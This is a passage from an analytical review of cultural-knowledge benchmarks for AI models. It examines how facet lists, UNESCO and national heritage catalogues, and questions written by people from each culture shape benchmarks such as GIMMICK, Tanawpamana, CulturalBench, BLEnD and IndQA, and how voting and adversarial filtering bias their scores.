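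The architecture facet is also very broad. It includes Vesuvius, as well as Japanese shrines and the Ram temple in Ayodhya, which believers may value for religious reasons. The list has no facet for history, family or education, so a Brazilian's answer of "family, education, financial hardship" was labelled as values. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues checked 258 labelled answers by hand and found 97% of the labels accurate, but they were checking whether each label fitted something in the answer, which would not reveal what a label had left out.

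The wording of the question also matters, because it mentions artifacts first, which may have made people think of monuments. Asked to define culture in the same survey, people mostly mentioned language, traditions, beliefs and art. Asked to pick the three most important of 19 social identities, 48% chose religion or tradition, 39% family and 29% education. Religion or tradition was among the top three in every country, but religious rituals received only 3.4% of the labels in the open answers. The questions measure somewhat different things, and none is about what people would want an AI model to know.

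Survey takers do not represent whole countries either. Van Liemt and colleagues warn that an online survey may favour people comfortable with technology. They aimed for an even spread of ages, but 80% of their Japanese respondents were under 35.

Even a perfect survey wouldn't determine which questions a benchmark should include. People may rightly name the Eiffel Tower as central to French culture, but every model can answer questions about it. If 45% of a benchmark's questions were about famous buildings, it would match people's answers better but probably distinguish less well between models.

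MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues also compared people's priorities with what models write. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all since superseded, 85 prompts about each country, such as requests to describe it or its culture, and ran each prompt five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro then marked which facets each answer mentioned, and the researchers calculated each facet's share of the mentions. The models' mentions were spread much more evenly across facets than people's priorities were. GPT-4o and Claude also matched people less well in countries culturally more distant from the United States, but Gemini showed no such trend.

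The three models' errors (the differences between their shares and people's) were almost identical, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.968 to 0.977. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues see this as evidence of a bias in the web data that all the models learned from. They compare it to the "tourist gaze", the sociologist John Urry's term for an outsider's attention to whatever is exotic.

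The method could produce nearly the same errors in all three models even if they shared no bias. It records only whether an answer mentions a facet, not how much it says about it. Even if every answer mentions architecture, its share can reach 45% only if answers mention about two facets on average. Some of the prompts ask the model to tell everything it knows about a country. Answers to these prompts will mention most of the 11 facets, so each facet gets a share of about 9%. Subtracting the same human figures from three nearly flat profiles gives three nearly identical sets of errors, wherever the models got their knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that their count may miss emphasis and that people and models had different tasks. They defend the difference in tasks on the grounds that users do make such requests. Calling the models touristic is also a little odd, since the people were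 the ones who mostly named landmarks.

### One list for every country

Branco and colleagues object to using any single list of facets for different countries. They argue that asking about every country's history, food and holidays views each culture from the same external standpoint. The resulting facts may be about a country without being part of its culture. For example, most Portuguese people live in buildings of three to seven floors, but they don't think of this as Portuguese culture. Branco and colleagues find the same fault in benchmarks of very different sizes, including SaudiCulture, which has 441 questions, and CultureSynth, which takes its subjects from a library classification.

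One alternative is a Portuguese benchmark of 327 questions whose writers were deliberately not told what counts as culture. Nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote questions that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should be able to answer. A separate team then checked the questions against guidelines.

It isn't clear how far dropping the list of facets moved the questions away from the usual topics. The guidelines' examples of good questions include the name of Portugal's first king, the year of the republican revolution and the number of World Cups the national team has won. These could have come from any list that included history and sport, though someone abroad would be unlikely to write another of the examples, about the town known as the capital of stone soup. Models did worse on the benchmark than on questions adapted from BLEnD, but the benchmark's questions also left out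 the country's name, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropping the list.

AlKhamissi and colleagues raise a more general objection that also applies to local lists. They recall that the anthropologist Franz Boas, writing in the early twentieth century, rejected the idea of a culture as a list of traits and wanted to understand each culture through its history. In their view, benchmarks that test cultural facts repeat this mistake. They would keep categories, but want researchers to work them out with the communities concerned and to compare how people use ideas such as kinship or authority in law, religion and everyday talk.

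The main defence of a shared list of facets is that one can't compare countries without it. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about landmarks and 50% of those about etiquette, whatever the country. If landmarks make up 80% of one country's questions and 20% of another's, and the rest are about etiquette, the model will score 82% on the first country and 58% on the second, although it knows both equally well. Dev and colleagues make a related complaint that existing benchmarks each cover different aspects of culture, so developers and policymakers can't combine the results to judge whether a model is ready for use in a particular place.

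A benchmark can use the same headings for every place without asking the same questions. *CultureConverse* (2026), which simulates conversations between users and assistants in ten places in East and Southeast Asia, has 7 domains and 42 subdomains, all described in general terms. The system adds local details later, when it brings in a particular user and information about the place. For example, a subdomain about dietary rules affecting a social or practical matter can become a Filipino Catholic's Lenten fast in a works canteen, a Muslim caterer's halal certification in Brunei or a Tamil Hindu student turning down beef in a hostel.

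This seems better than either a uniform set of questions or no list at all, especially if builders report a separate score for each heading. Readers who care more about etiquette than landmarks can then look at the scores that matter to them. Shared headings still don't make the questions equally hard. Text about halal certification is plentiful online, for instance, while the dietary rules of a small ethnic group may hardly appear there, so a score gap between two groups under one heading may reflect which rules the writers happened to choose.

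## Heritage catalogues and museum collections as a source of questions

After choosing countries and facets, benchmark builders must decide which festivals, crafts or buildings to ask about. Some rely on a heritage catalogue, a list of cultural practices, places or objects that specialists or officials have compiled. An entry usually has a name, a place of origin, a description and some pictures, which is most of what a benchmark item needs. But builders who use a catalogue also adopt its view of what counts as heritage, so it helps to know how its entries are chosen.

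### How a tradition reaches UNESCO's lists

UNESCO adopted the Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage in 2003. It describes the treaty as covering oral traditions, performing arts, rituals, festivals, crafts, and knowledge about nature and the universe. An older treaty established the World Heritage List, which covers historic buildings and landscapes.

Only the governments of countries that have joined the Convention can nominate a tradition, so the people who practise it can't list it themselves. Time Machine's *UNESCO Intangible Cultural Heritage* describes the files that governments submitted for traditions in need of urgent safeguarding in 2025. Each included a form, evidence that the community consented, an extract from the national heritage inventory, ten photographs and a video. A custom that isn't in a national inventory therefore can't be nominated.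 UNESCO also limits how many files it processes. For the 2021 round, its *Deadline for the 2021 cycle nominations* (2020) announced that staff would process about 50, with at least one from each country that applied over a two-year period.

An advisory group called the Evaluation Body then assesses the files (Skounti, 2018, *Report of the ICHIC Evaluation Body 2015 2017*). A committee of 24 countries, elected by the Convention's members, meets once a year and makes the final decision (Chu and Liu, 2026, *UNESCO's Intangible Heritage Conference Held in China for the First Time*). If the committee agrees, it "inscribes" the tradition as an element. UNESCO then publishes the nomination, with photographs, videos and the evidence of consent, for anyone to browse (ICCROM, *UNESCO Lists of Intangible Cultural Heritage*).

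These last steps remove few traditions. The committee considered 64 nominations at its 2026 session (People's Daily, *What to know about UNESCO intangible cultural heritage meeting in China's Xiamen*, 2026) and approved 60 (Xinhua, *UNESCO meeting in China adds 60 elements to intangible cultural heritage lists*, 2026). Most of the selection happens within countries. China has identified more than 100,000 items of intangible heritage, of which 1,557 have national status. Before the 2026 session, it had only 45 entries on UNESCO's lists or its register of good safeguarding practices, though no other country had more.

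UNESCO's lists of intangible cultural heritage now have 903 elements from 161 countries, but some large countries are missing because they never joined the convention. Memoriamedia's *e-Inventories of Intangible Cultural Heritage*, an older overview, names the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Britain and Singapore as non-members. Britain and Singapore have since joined. When Britain became the 183rd member in 2024, UNESCO also named the ten other countries that had joined over the previous seven years, and the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were not among them. A benchmark that relies on the lists from that time can't include questions about Thanksgiving or the Māori haka.

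### From a UNESCO entry to a benchmark item

UNESCO lets anyone download its intangible heritage data as a linked database. For GIMMICK, Schneider and colleagues extracted 728 elements from 144 countries, each with its title, description, countries, photographs and at least one YouTube video. They built six tasks from this material.

To produce the picture questions, Schneider and colleagues gave GPT-4o each photograph with the element's title, description and countries of origin. They asked for questions that required both the picture and knowledge of the tradition to answer. GPT-4o wrote 17,369 question-answer pairs. An automatic filter then removed a pair if the question contained a word like "could" or "maybe", if the answer was too abstract to show in a photograph, or if the answer did not appear word for word in UNESCO's description. This left 9,900 pairs.

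The word-for-word rule stops GPT-4o from making up answers, but it also makes UNESCO's term the only accepted one. One question, paired with a photograph of the Sidama people of Ethiopia, is which festival they are celebrating. The answer is "Fichee-Chambalaalla", which UNESCO's title gives as the Sidama New Year festival. A model that replied "the Sidama New Year" would be right but get no credit, because a reply must begin with the accepted answer.

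Eighteen trained annotators then checked 4,114 pairs against seven requirements for the question and four for the answer, and 2,826 pairs (69%) met them all. Five annotators reviewed these and kept the 2,233 on which they agreed. The 31% that failed the first human check had already passed the automatic filters, so a benchmark that used GPT-4o's questions without human checks would probably contain many bad ones.

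The video questions reuse the picture questions, with "image" changed to "video". Schneider and colleagues took one frame per second from each element's YouTube video and used an image-comparison model to find the frame most like the original photograph. They cut a ten-second clip around that frame and dropped the clip if the match was poor. An annotator checked 400 of the 2,001 clips and accepted 95% of those, and the final set has 1,809. The clips have no sound, which is a drawback for a collection with so much music.

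The other four tasks use the entries more directly. In two, the model gets an element's title, its pictures or both, and chooses the region or country it comes from. In the last two, it has to name the element or describe it, and GPT-4o scores the reply from 0 to 100 against UNESCO's title or description.

### Which regions and subjects the lists favour

Asia and the Pacific has 226 of GIMMICK's 728 elements, and sub-Saharan Africa has 73. The picture questions are spread quite differently from the elements, according to Schneider and colleagues' figures. The last two columns of the table leave out elements that belong to more than one region.

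| Region | All elements | Picture questions | Picture questions per element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | 226 | 444 | 2.1 |
| Eastern Europe | 150 | 302 | 2.4 |
| Western Europe and North America | 149 | 241 | 1.9 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 98 | 420 | 4.4 |
| Arab states | 76 | 375 | 5.3 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 73 | 388 | 5.5 |

Sub-Saharan Africa has more picture questions than the West, but they concern at most 71 elements, with five or six questions on each. Hundreds of questions about a few dozen traditions are weaker evidence of what a model knows about a region than the same number of questions, each about a different tradition. They may also be harder, because the fifth question about a festival is more likely than the first to be about a minor detail.

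The number of elements per country in each region is unclear, because the paper's country counts for the six regions add up to 169, not 144. The list behind these counts apparently includes countries with no elements, since it contains Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, which had not joined the Convention in time to nominate anything. In this list, the group called "Western Europe and North America" doesn't include the United States, and in practice its questions are about Western Europe and a few neighbours, such as Türkiye.

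The imbalance between regions is shrinking slowly. Twelve of the 60 elements approved in 2026 came from Africa, according to Xinhua, and four African countries had their first element approved. A benchmark built from the lists today could draw on about 175 more elements than GIMMICK did.

The lists also favour some subjects. Of GIMMICK's 2,233 picture questions, 515 are about music, instruments or dance and 392 are about rituals or festivals, while 110 are about food and drink, 13 about customs and three about education. GIMMICK's 57 facets are labels that GPT-4o gave to the questions as it wrote them, and 38 of the labels have three questions or fewer. One label is "unknown", and "symbols" and "symbolism" are separate labels. The largest, "traditions", has 390 questions and could cover almost any subject.

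### What the models of 2024 knew about UNESCO's heritage

Schneider and colleagues tested 31 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken these. GPT-4o did best on the picture questions, scoring 25% overall and 32% for the West, though it may have benefited from having drafted the questions. The two largest open models, with over 70 billion parameters, averaged 24.0% for the West and 9.3% for sub-Saharan Africa, the widest regional gap in the study at 14.72 points.

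The gap is too large to be chance. Even if a model got either all or none of the questions about each African element right, a difference of this size would be unlikely to arise by chance with 71 elements. Local spellings don't seem to explain it either. Besides having GPT-4o judge the replies, Schneider and colleagues measured how probable the accepted answers were under three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL model, which involves no replies to mark. The two larger versions assigned lower probabilities to answers about the Arab states and sub-Saharan Africa than to those about Europe and Asia. But this test still uses UNESCO's spelling, so it would also penalise a model that had learned another name for a festival.

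Regional differences nearly disappeared when models only had to say where an element came from. They chose the right country 85% of the time on average and the right region 81% of the time. The West even had the lowest accuracy on regions. Schneider and colleagues suggest that this is because traditions elsewhere look and sound more distinctive. The titles probably help too. One ends with "Guaraní ancestral drink in Paraguay", and models did much worse with the pictures alone. Choosing Ethiopia for the "New Year festival of the Sidama people" takes much less knowledge than naming the festival from a photograph.

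Adding a country cue to the picture questions raised scores by about half in most regions and nearly doubled them for sub-Saharan Africa in two of the larger open models. Naming only the region helped little and sometimes lowered scores slightly. The scores for sub-Saharan Africa started so low that a model that went from 9% to 18% would still be behind its peers' score for the West without any cue. Still, the result suggests that these models had learned about some African traditions but couldn't identify the country from the photograph.

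Larger models did better, especially on the picture questions, where the correlation between size and accuracy was 0.62. It was weaker on every other task and only 0.16 for choosing the region. These correlations partly depend on guesses, because companies don't publish the size of their models. Schneider and colleagues entered one trillion parameters for most of the commercial models and 500 billion for the two smaller ones. Larger models also had a smaller regional gap. Between the West and the weakest region, accuracy fell by 63% for the small models and 42% for the commercial ones.

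Models generally did best with both title and pictures. A model that accepted pictures was often worse at describing traditions than the text-only model on which it was supposedly based. For Asia and the Pacific, the text-only Qwen2.5 72B scored 51 out of 100, and Qwen2-VL 72B scored 40. Schneider and colleagues think that models lose some cultural knowledge when they are trained to handle pictures. This pair is weak evidence for that, because Alibaba built Qwen2-VL on Qwen2 rather than Qwen2.5, so some of the gap may reflect improvements between generations.

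The commercial models answered 30% of the questions on food correctly but only 10% of those on festivals and 8% of those on rituals. Schneider and colleagues conclude that models do better on the tangible parts of a culture than on the intangible ones. This is plausible, but the wording of the answers could produce the same pattern. Many dishes and ingredients have a usual English name, while a festival's accepted name may be a long word in a local language with several possible spellings. The 30% is also a rough figure because it is based on 96 questions.

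### Registries of sites and monuments

UNESCO's lists cover many countries thinly. SEA-VQA, a picture test for Southeast Asia, draws on UNESCO's collection, but its Philippine part has 69 pictures of six practices, as De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti (2026) point out in *Tanawpamana*. The Philippines has over 180 ethnolinguistic groups. Benchmark builders who want more detail about one country can use a list of its historic places, but such a list leaves out living traditions.

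Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that made CultureScope, started *ChinaHeritaQA* from China's 60 World Heritage sites. They wanted pictures that look like what visitors see, so they searched the Chinese social media platform Weibo for each site's name and collected more than 50,000 images. After removing selfies, tickets, souvenirs and poor photographs, they had 2,279 pictures of 51 sites. GPT-4o condensed encyclopedia articles and UNESCO's texts into a structured record for each site, and annotators checked the records. The team used them to make 14,133 multiple-choice questions of seven kinds, in Chinese and English. Some ask which site a picture shows, and others ask for the site's dynasty, function or history. The four wrong options normally include a site of the same type, one from the same province and one outside China.

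The number of questions makes the benchmark look more detailed than it is. The records describe whole sites, so a question about a site's main function has the same right answer for every photograph of that site. With an average of 277 questions and 45 photographs per site, the benchmark thoroughly tests whether a model can recognise a place from different angles, but it asks for fairly few facts. Weibo's users also influenced which places are covered. Shanxi and Chongqing provide 24% of the questions, while provinces such as Shandong and Qinghai have fewer than 100 each.

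The best of the six open models, Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged 82%, while three college-educated Chinese speakers averaged 67% on a sample of 350 questions. The model identified 95% of the sites but gave the right dynasty for only 64%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising heritage but struggle to understand it. The human scores cast doubt on this, because people's accuracy also fell, from 76% on naming the site to 45% on dating it, and the model led them by about 20 points on both tasks. Dating a building from a photograph is hard, and the three people all gave the same answer to only 16% of the dating questions.

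Unlike other sources, a catalogue can provide a correct answer that hardly anyone in the country knows. A model that fails such a question lacks specialist knowledge rather than something every Chinese adult knows. The human evaluators were not heritage experts, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so their scores reflect ordinary knowledge rather than the best that people can do.

For Tanawpamana, De Leon and colleagues used Talapamana, the official registry of Philippine heritage. They picked 499 churches, bridges, forts, monuments and other sites and found one image of each, mostly on Wikimedia Commons. They generated most of the 4,046 questions directly from the registry's data by fixed rules, so no language model could introduce mistakes into those questions. GPT-4o mini drafted the other 365, which ask about a site's history, and the researchers reviewed every one.

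The most useful part of the design is a pair of recognition tests that differ only in the wrong options. In the easy test, a model has to tell a church from, say, a bridge, a fort and an old house. In the hard test, all four options belong to the same category. The seven models scored between 90% and 99% on the easy test and between 59% and 93% on the hard one, where Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash came first and the next best model got 69%. All seven are small or older models, so a stronger one could probably score above 93%. The gap between the two tests suggests that a good score on a recognition task may only mean that a model can tell what kind of building it is looking at.

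Models also identified a site's location more accurately from its name than from its picture. Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 91% with names to 84% with pictures, and GPT-5.4 Mini's fell by 24 points. De Leon and colleagues asked the same question about the same sites both ways, with the same four options, so the drop must come from failing to recognise the building. This makes their result easier to interpret than GIMMICK's comparison of models with and without vision.

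Officials' choices affect a national registry just as they affect UNESCO's lists. Among the Philippine sites in the benchmark, religious buildings make up 44% of those with one of the four highest designations, such as National Cultural Treasure, but under 4% of the rest. Only 10% of the benchmark's sites in Mindanao, the large southern island, have such a designation, compared with 51% in Metro Manila. De Leon and colleagues also couldn't find enough usable pictures for many types of site in Mindanao.

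On the hard test, models scored 69% both on Mindanao and in the rest of the country, though one might have expected them to do worse on Mindanao. De Leon and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into this. There were only 52 sites from Mindanao, so a gap of up to about eight points could have gone unnoticed. More importantly, a site could enter the benchmark only if somebody had put a good picture of it online, and those are the sites that models are most likely to have seen. The same problem affects any benchmark that needs photographs of neglected places.

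One type of question in Tanawpamana asks which of four sites has a given official status. This was the hardest type, with scores from 34% to 59%. These questions test knowledge of the registry well, but someone could know a great deal about a church without knowing whether it is an Important Cultural Property. Officials also change these designations. De Leon and colleagues copied the registry in January 2026 and it had been updated by May, so they recommend refreshing this part of the benchmark or leaving it out of future comparisons.

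Museum collections are much like these registries, since curators choose the objects and write the records. The collections suit questions about art and artefacts better than questions about how people live. Their coverage can also be uneven. Zhang and colleagues note that Artpedia, a dataset that pairs artworks with descriptions, concentrates on Western art. They also mention VULCA-Bench, which moves from recognising works to art criticism. An art critic's interpretation has no single correct wording, so a test based on it loses one of the main advantages of a catalogue, an answer that someone can look up.

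### Reliable facts, uncertain rights and official prose

The strongest argument for catalogues is that their facts have already been checked to some extent. UNESCO's entries went through a national inventory, an advisory body and a committee. Schneider and colleagues' annotators only had to compare each question with a picture and a text. They could never have verified the names of instruments and festivals in so many countries from scratch.

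Even after that checking, some labels are unsafe to use as answers, because UNESCO lists only the countries whose governments nominated an element. Its entry for engraving on gold, silver and copper names ten Arab countries, including Morocco, Iraq and Yemen, but not Syria, although Damascus is famous for its engraved metalwork. In GIMMICK's country task, the wrong options come from the same region as the right one, so Syria could appear as a wrong answer to a question about a craft that Syrians practise. More governments now nominate shared traditions together. The 2026 session had 18 such nominations, twice as many as the year before, according to People's Daily. This should make the labels more accurate, but neighbouring countries that share a tradition and stay out of its nomination will still count as wrong answers.

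Catalogues are also useful for their pictures, but the right to use these can be unclear. UNESCO's open-access terms refer to texts, while its photographs and videos carry the name of a photographer or institution but no licence. Schneider and colleagues emailed several times to ask and got no answer, so they assumed that the pictures were open too and invited copyright holders to contact them. Tanawpamana avoids the problem by recording the source, author and licence of each of its 499 images. Most have a Creative Commons licence or are in the public domain, and seven are government works for non-commercial research only.

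Models have probably trained on UNESCO's descriptions, which have been on the web for years in several languages. A model may therefore answer a question because it remembers the entry, without knowing anything else about the tradition. But if models had memorised the entries well, they would be expected to score above 25% on questions whose answers all appear in them. Memorisation is a greater concern for the description task, where the model can be given the title and the accepted answer is UNESCO's whole text. Because UNESCO adds new elements each year, builders could check for memorisation by comparing a model's scores on entries published before and after its training ended, provided the traditions were about equally well known.

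The descriptions are also official prose, and most are flattering. According to UNESCO's entries, the cherry festival in Sefrou is a source of pride and belonging, and the Sidama New Year promotes good governance. Governments want their nominations to succeed, so they have little reason to mention that some people find a festival boring or too expensive. GIMMICK's picture questions mostly avoid this language because their answers have to be visible in a photograph. The description task doesn't, so a model that writes like a nomination file may score better than one that gives a franker account.

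Ordinary life is the biggest gap in heritage catalogues. People propose a tradition for a heritage list because they value it, and often because they fear losing it, so songs and crafts get in more easily than school lunches or bus queues. Some everyday habits do qualify. The nomination for Chinese cuisine, which UNESCO inscribed in 2026, covers shared meals and table manners as well as cooking. But Singapore's government is unlikely to nominate the habit of reserving a seat with a packet of tissues, so benchmark builders will have to learn about it from Singaporeans.

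## Questions written by people from the culture

CulturalBench, BLEnD, CVQA, CulturalVQA, IndQA and CulturALL all had people from the culture write questions, answers or both. This brings in habits that heritage committees would not consider. It also makes a benchmark depend on whom the builders asked, what they asked for and which replies they discarded, and each of these decisions favours some customs over others.

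### What people choose to write about

CulturalBench's recruits had the most freedom, since they could start from anything in their own lives, and people from different countries wrote about different subjects. According to Chiu and colleagues, 14 of the 36 Italian questions are about food, and 10 of the 42 Israeli ones are about religion. This may reflect what Italians and Israelis see as typical of their countries, but it also weights each country's score towards a different subject.

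No recruit could write more than seven questions, so the Italian ones must come from at least six people. Without such a limit, one person's interests can determine most of a country's questions. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) went through all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, and found 128 about Colombia. Of these, 117 ask when a municipality was founded. They traced those 117, which make up 2.70% of the whole test, to one contributor. Another 234 questions concern the rest of the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), so Colombia accounts for 35% of SimpleQA's questions about the Global South.

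SimpleQA isn't a cultural benchmark, and OpenAI had no particular reason to balance its countries. But a model could learn nearly all the answers about Colombia from a table of founding dates, so counting questions by country would overstate how well SimpleQA tests knowledge of Colombia. Zahra and colleagues also claim, less convincingly, that every SimpleQA question depends on English-language archives. Colombian towns keep their records in Spanish, and the audit gave every question its middle score, which is for questions that sources in other languages could also answer.

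Asking the same questions everywhere prevents this imbalance. For BLEnD, Myung and colleagues had at least two people from each of the 16 countries and regions write 10 to 15 questions on each of six subjects, with instructions to avoid stereotypes. The researchers then removed duplicates and any question that made sense in only one place, such as one with the name of a national festival, and turned the remaining 500 into templates.

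This procedure selects for subjects that apply in every country. The tissue packet could get into BLEnD only through a general question about how people reserve seats, and a custom with no counterpart elsewhere couldn't get in at all. But the questions are equally broad for every country, which CulturalBench can't ensure because its Italian and Israeli recruits may write questions of different difficulty.

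OpenAI worked on IndQA with 261 Indian specialists, such as journalists, linguists, scholars and artists. The group included a Telugu actor who has appeared in more than 750 films, a grandmaster who coaches top-100 chess players and a professor who studies the temples of Odisha. Each specialist wrote difficult questions about their own region and field, along with ideal answers and marking criteria. Other experts reviewed the questions until everyone was satisfied.

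A question that a temple scholar finds hard is probably beyond most people in Odisha, so failing IndQA is weak evidence about whether a model knows what ordinary Indians know. The specialists wrote different questions in each of the 12 languages, and OpenAI warns against using the scores to compare languages. If the Odia questions were more obscure than the Tamil ones, a model could score lower in Odia even if it read both languages equally well.

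Lin and colleagues used both local writers and a language model to create CulturALL, a benchmark of 2,610 items in 14 languages on 51 countries and regions. Each item describes an everyday situation and asks a question with one objective answer. Writers drew on their own experience and could also adapt ideas from English translations of one another's items, as when a question about a visa for Hong Kong prompts a French writer to ask about a Belgian work permit. GPT-4o produced further items by rewriting questions from older datasets and drafting new ones from posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform.

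The researchers searched Xiaohongshu in Chinese for each region's name together with a topic and collected 3,518 pages. GPT-4o translated each page into the region's main language and then drafted a question. These items probably favour whatever Chinese travellers, students and workers abroad notice and write about. People from the region may find such a question correct but would hardly have thought to ask it. Finally, annotators reviewed the items that others or the model had written. They accepted 75.0% unchanged, corrected 8.1% and rejected 16.9%.

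### Starting from a picture

Software did much of the picture selection for CulturalVQA. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* describes how the team started with CANDLE's 1.1 million statements, collected pictures from the linked source pages, and removed any with an unsuitable size, shape or keyword. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, and dropped every picture that scored below a threshold.

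The pages are in English, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably leaves out important details. They worry less about CLIP, because all the pictures came from pages about culture. But CLIP learned from captioned pictures on the web, so it may give a low score to a good photograph of a ritual that rarely appears there. In the team's own check, the threshold kept 96% of the relevant pictures, which is reassuring, but losses could be heavier than average for the least documented countries.

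Annotators from each country saw the pictures that passed and skipped nearly 20% of them as irrelevant or unfamiliar. Skipping unfamiliar pictures avoids bad questions, but it can also remove customs from parts of the country that the annotator doesn't know. For the remaining pictures, annotators wrote questions that someone from their culture could easily answer and an outsider would find hard. One of the Indian questions is which planet people compare the cow with. The accepted answer is Earth, and GPT-4o said Jupiter. Instructions like these favour what sets a country apart, so much of what Indians share with Nepalis, for example, may never come up.

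Annotators then answered the questions in one to three words, using local names where these were common, such as "naan" rather than "Indian bread". GPT-4o averaged 61% over the 11 countries, compared with 46% for InternVL 1.5, the best open model at the time. The gap was widest for Ethiopia, at 30 points.

GPT-4o scored highest on Brazil, with 76%, ahead of Canada with 72% and the United States with 67%, even though it was trained largely on English text. The researchers attribute this to many of the Brazilian questions needing only a rough look at the picture. People from Brazil scored only about two points higher than GPT-4o on the Brazilian questions, whereas the gap was over 13 points for Iran, Nigeria, India, Turkey and Ethiopia. Country scores in a benchmark like this partly measure how hard each country's writers made their questions, and comparing the model with people from the same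 country corrects for some of that.

Only two people worked on each CVQA question, a writer and a checker, according to a comparison by Chiu and colleagues. A checker can catch a wrong dish name or a badly worded option. But if the writer and checker come from the same city, neither may notice that people elsewhere in the country call the dish something else.

### What a vote of five people keeps

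CulturalBench put much more effort into checking its questions and discarded about half of them. The first version shrank from 2,486 questions to 1,227. For the final version, the four-out-of-five rule left 1,696 of just over 3,000. Some of the discarded questions were surely badly written, but others concerned customs on which people in the country differ, and a vote can't show which are which.

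A simple probability calculation shows how the rule affects customs of different popularity. If the five annotators are a random sample of the country, the chance that at least four of them tick a given answer depends on the share of the population that would tick it, as follows.

| Share of the population that would tick the answer | Chance that the answer gets four or more votes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 92% |
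| 80% | 74% |
| 70% | 53% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 30% | 3% |

The rule is good at removing the customs of small minorities, but it also rejects about a quarter of the answers that 80% of people would accept and keeps nearly a fifth of those that only half would accept. Five annotators are too few to distinguish a broad consensus from chance agreement, and Chiu and colleagues partly acknowledge this by describing their small panels as a limitation. Recruiting more would have been difficult, since Prolific had, for example, fewer than 30 active workers from Bangladesh.

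The rule also affects the human score of 92.4% that Chiu and colleagues compare models with. Every question has an accepted answer that at least 80% of its annotators ticked. If the human score comes from those same annotators, it was bound to be high, and a new group of people from the 45 places would probably score lower.

On the harder version, seven leading models averaged 57.9% for North America, 51.5% for South Asia, 41.5% for South America and 37.8% for the Middle East. Chiu and colleagues suggest that models see more web text about North America and that many of the people who help train them live in India. They may well be right, but recruits in each region wrote their own questions, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap here too. Models made in a region didn't do better on questions about it. GPT-4o scored 64.6% on East Asia, ahead of the Chinese models DeepSeek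 V3 (61.3%) and Qwen 2.5 (58.8%), and it beat the French model Mistral Large on Western Europe by almost 12 points.

In BLEnD, five people from each place answered every question in their own words, with up to three answers each, and no vote decided which questions to keep. They could also reply that the question did "not apply to our culture", that it had no specific answer or that they didn't know. The researchers discarded each "don't know" and asked someone else until they had five proper replies or more than five people had failed to answer. One or two people from the place then removed answers based on a misunderstanding, merged different wordings such as "go to bed" and "sleep", and translated everything into English.

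Myung and colleagues count any of the remaining answers as correct. If two people name one snack, two name another and the fifth names a third, all three snacks are accepted, whereas Chiu and colleagues would drop the question from CulturalBench. Accepting every answer keeps contested customs in the benchmark but makes them easier to get right than customs on which everyone agrees.

Accuracy still varied widely between places. Averaged over 16 models, accuracy on short-answer questions in the local language was 79% for the United States, 69% for Spain, 51% for Iran, 21% for Northern Nigeria and 12% for Ethiopia. Much of the Ethiopian gap comes from the language, because models did better on the same questions in English than in Amharic. But language can't explain why GPT-4 scored almost 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, since the questions for both were in Korean.

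The North Korean figures need some caution. Myung and colleagues required annotators to have spent more than half their lives in the place they described, but relaxed this rule for North Korea because so few North Koreans were available. These annotators had presumably left the country, so the accepted answers may describe life there some years ago. Even so, GPT-4's mistakes suggest that it confuses North and South Korea. It often described South Korean habits when asked about the North, and used words that only South Koreans use.

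In a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers, reviewers judged 48% of those about Ethiopia to be stereotypes. The model tended to answer almost any question about food in West Java with seblak, one of the region's best-known dishes. Such mistakes would be hard to find in a benchmark of famous customs, where the stereotype is often the right answer.

Myung and colleagues also turned the replies into multiple-choice questions, using the most popular answer as the correct option and other countries' answers as the wrong ones. Scores were higher, but the ranking of the countries hardly changed. Some templates produced far more questions than others. Of Iran's 3,699 multiple-choice questions, 2,135 are about holidays and leisure and only 50 are about the family. Since models generally did worse on holidays than on work or education, a plain average over these questions could make it seem that they know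 less about Iran than they do.

### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

Voting removes questions that people disagree on. Many builders also remove or rewrite questions that are easy for models, a practice researchers call adversarial filtering, because a test on which every model scores 95% doesn't show how the models differ.

OpenAI tested its strongest models at the time (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) on each IndQA question and kept only the questions that most of these models failed. Lin and colleagues filtered items with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, and counted an item as hard if at most one of the three got it right. They sent easier items back to annotators to make them harder, but annotators could leave an item unchanged if they saw no way to do so.

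Filtering lowers the scores of the models used as the filter more than those of other models. For example, four models might each answer 60% of questions correctly, with unrelated mistakes. If a builder uses three of them as a filter and keeps only the questions that at least two of the three fail, about 35% of the questions remain. On these, each of the three filter models scores 27%, while the fourth still scores 60%. Real models tend to fail the same questions, so the fourth model's score would fall too, and the gap would be smaller.

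OpenAI says that its filter could put its own models at a disadvantage compared with other companies' models and could distort GPT-5's relative performance. It doesn't estimate how large the effect is. It recommends using IndQA to follow one family of models over time, but the filter can distort that comparison too. In the example above, a new model no better than the three filter models would score more than twice as high as they did, just because nobody had selected the questions that it fails. Some of the progress that IndQA shows between the filter models and their successors could come from this selection.

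CulturALL's results don't point to a large advantage for companies outside the filter. Google had no model in the filter, and without web search its Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.89%, only slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5 (37.59%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (36.70%). The best score was 44.48%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Lin and colleagues tested the leading models of August 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

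These scores are low partly because of a second filter. Lin and colleagues dropped every question that all 15 of their test set-ups (a model with a given level of reasoning, with or without web search) answered correctly. Putting 100 of these questions back would raise the best score from 44.48% to 46.5%. Because the set lacks the easiest questions, the score is a poor guide to how often the model would answer a person's ordinary question incorrectly.

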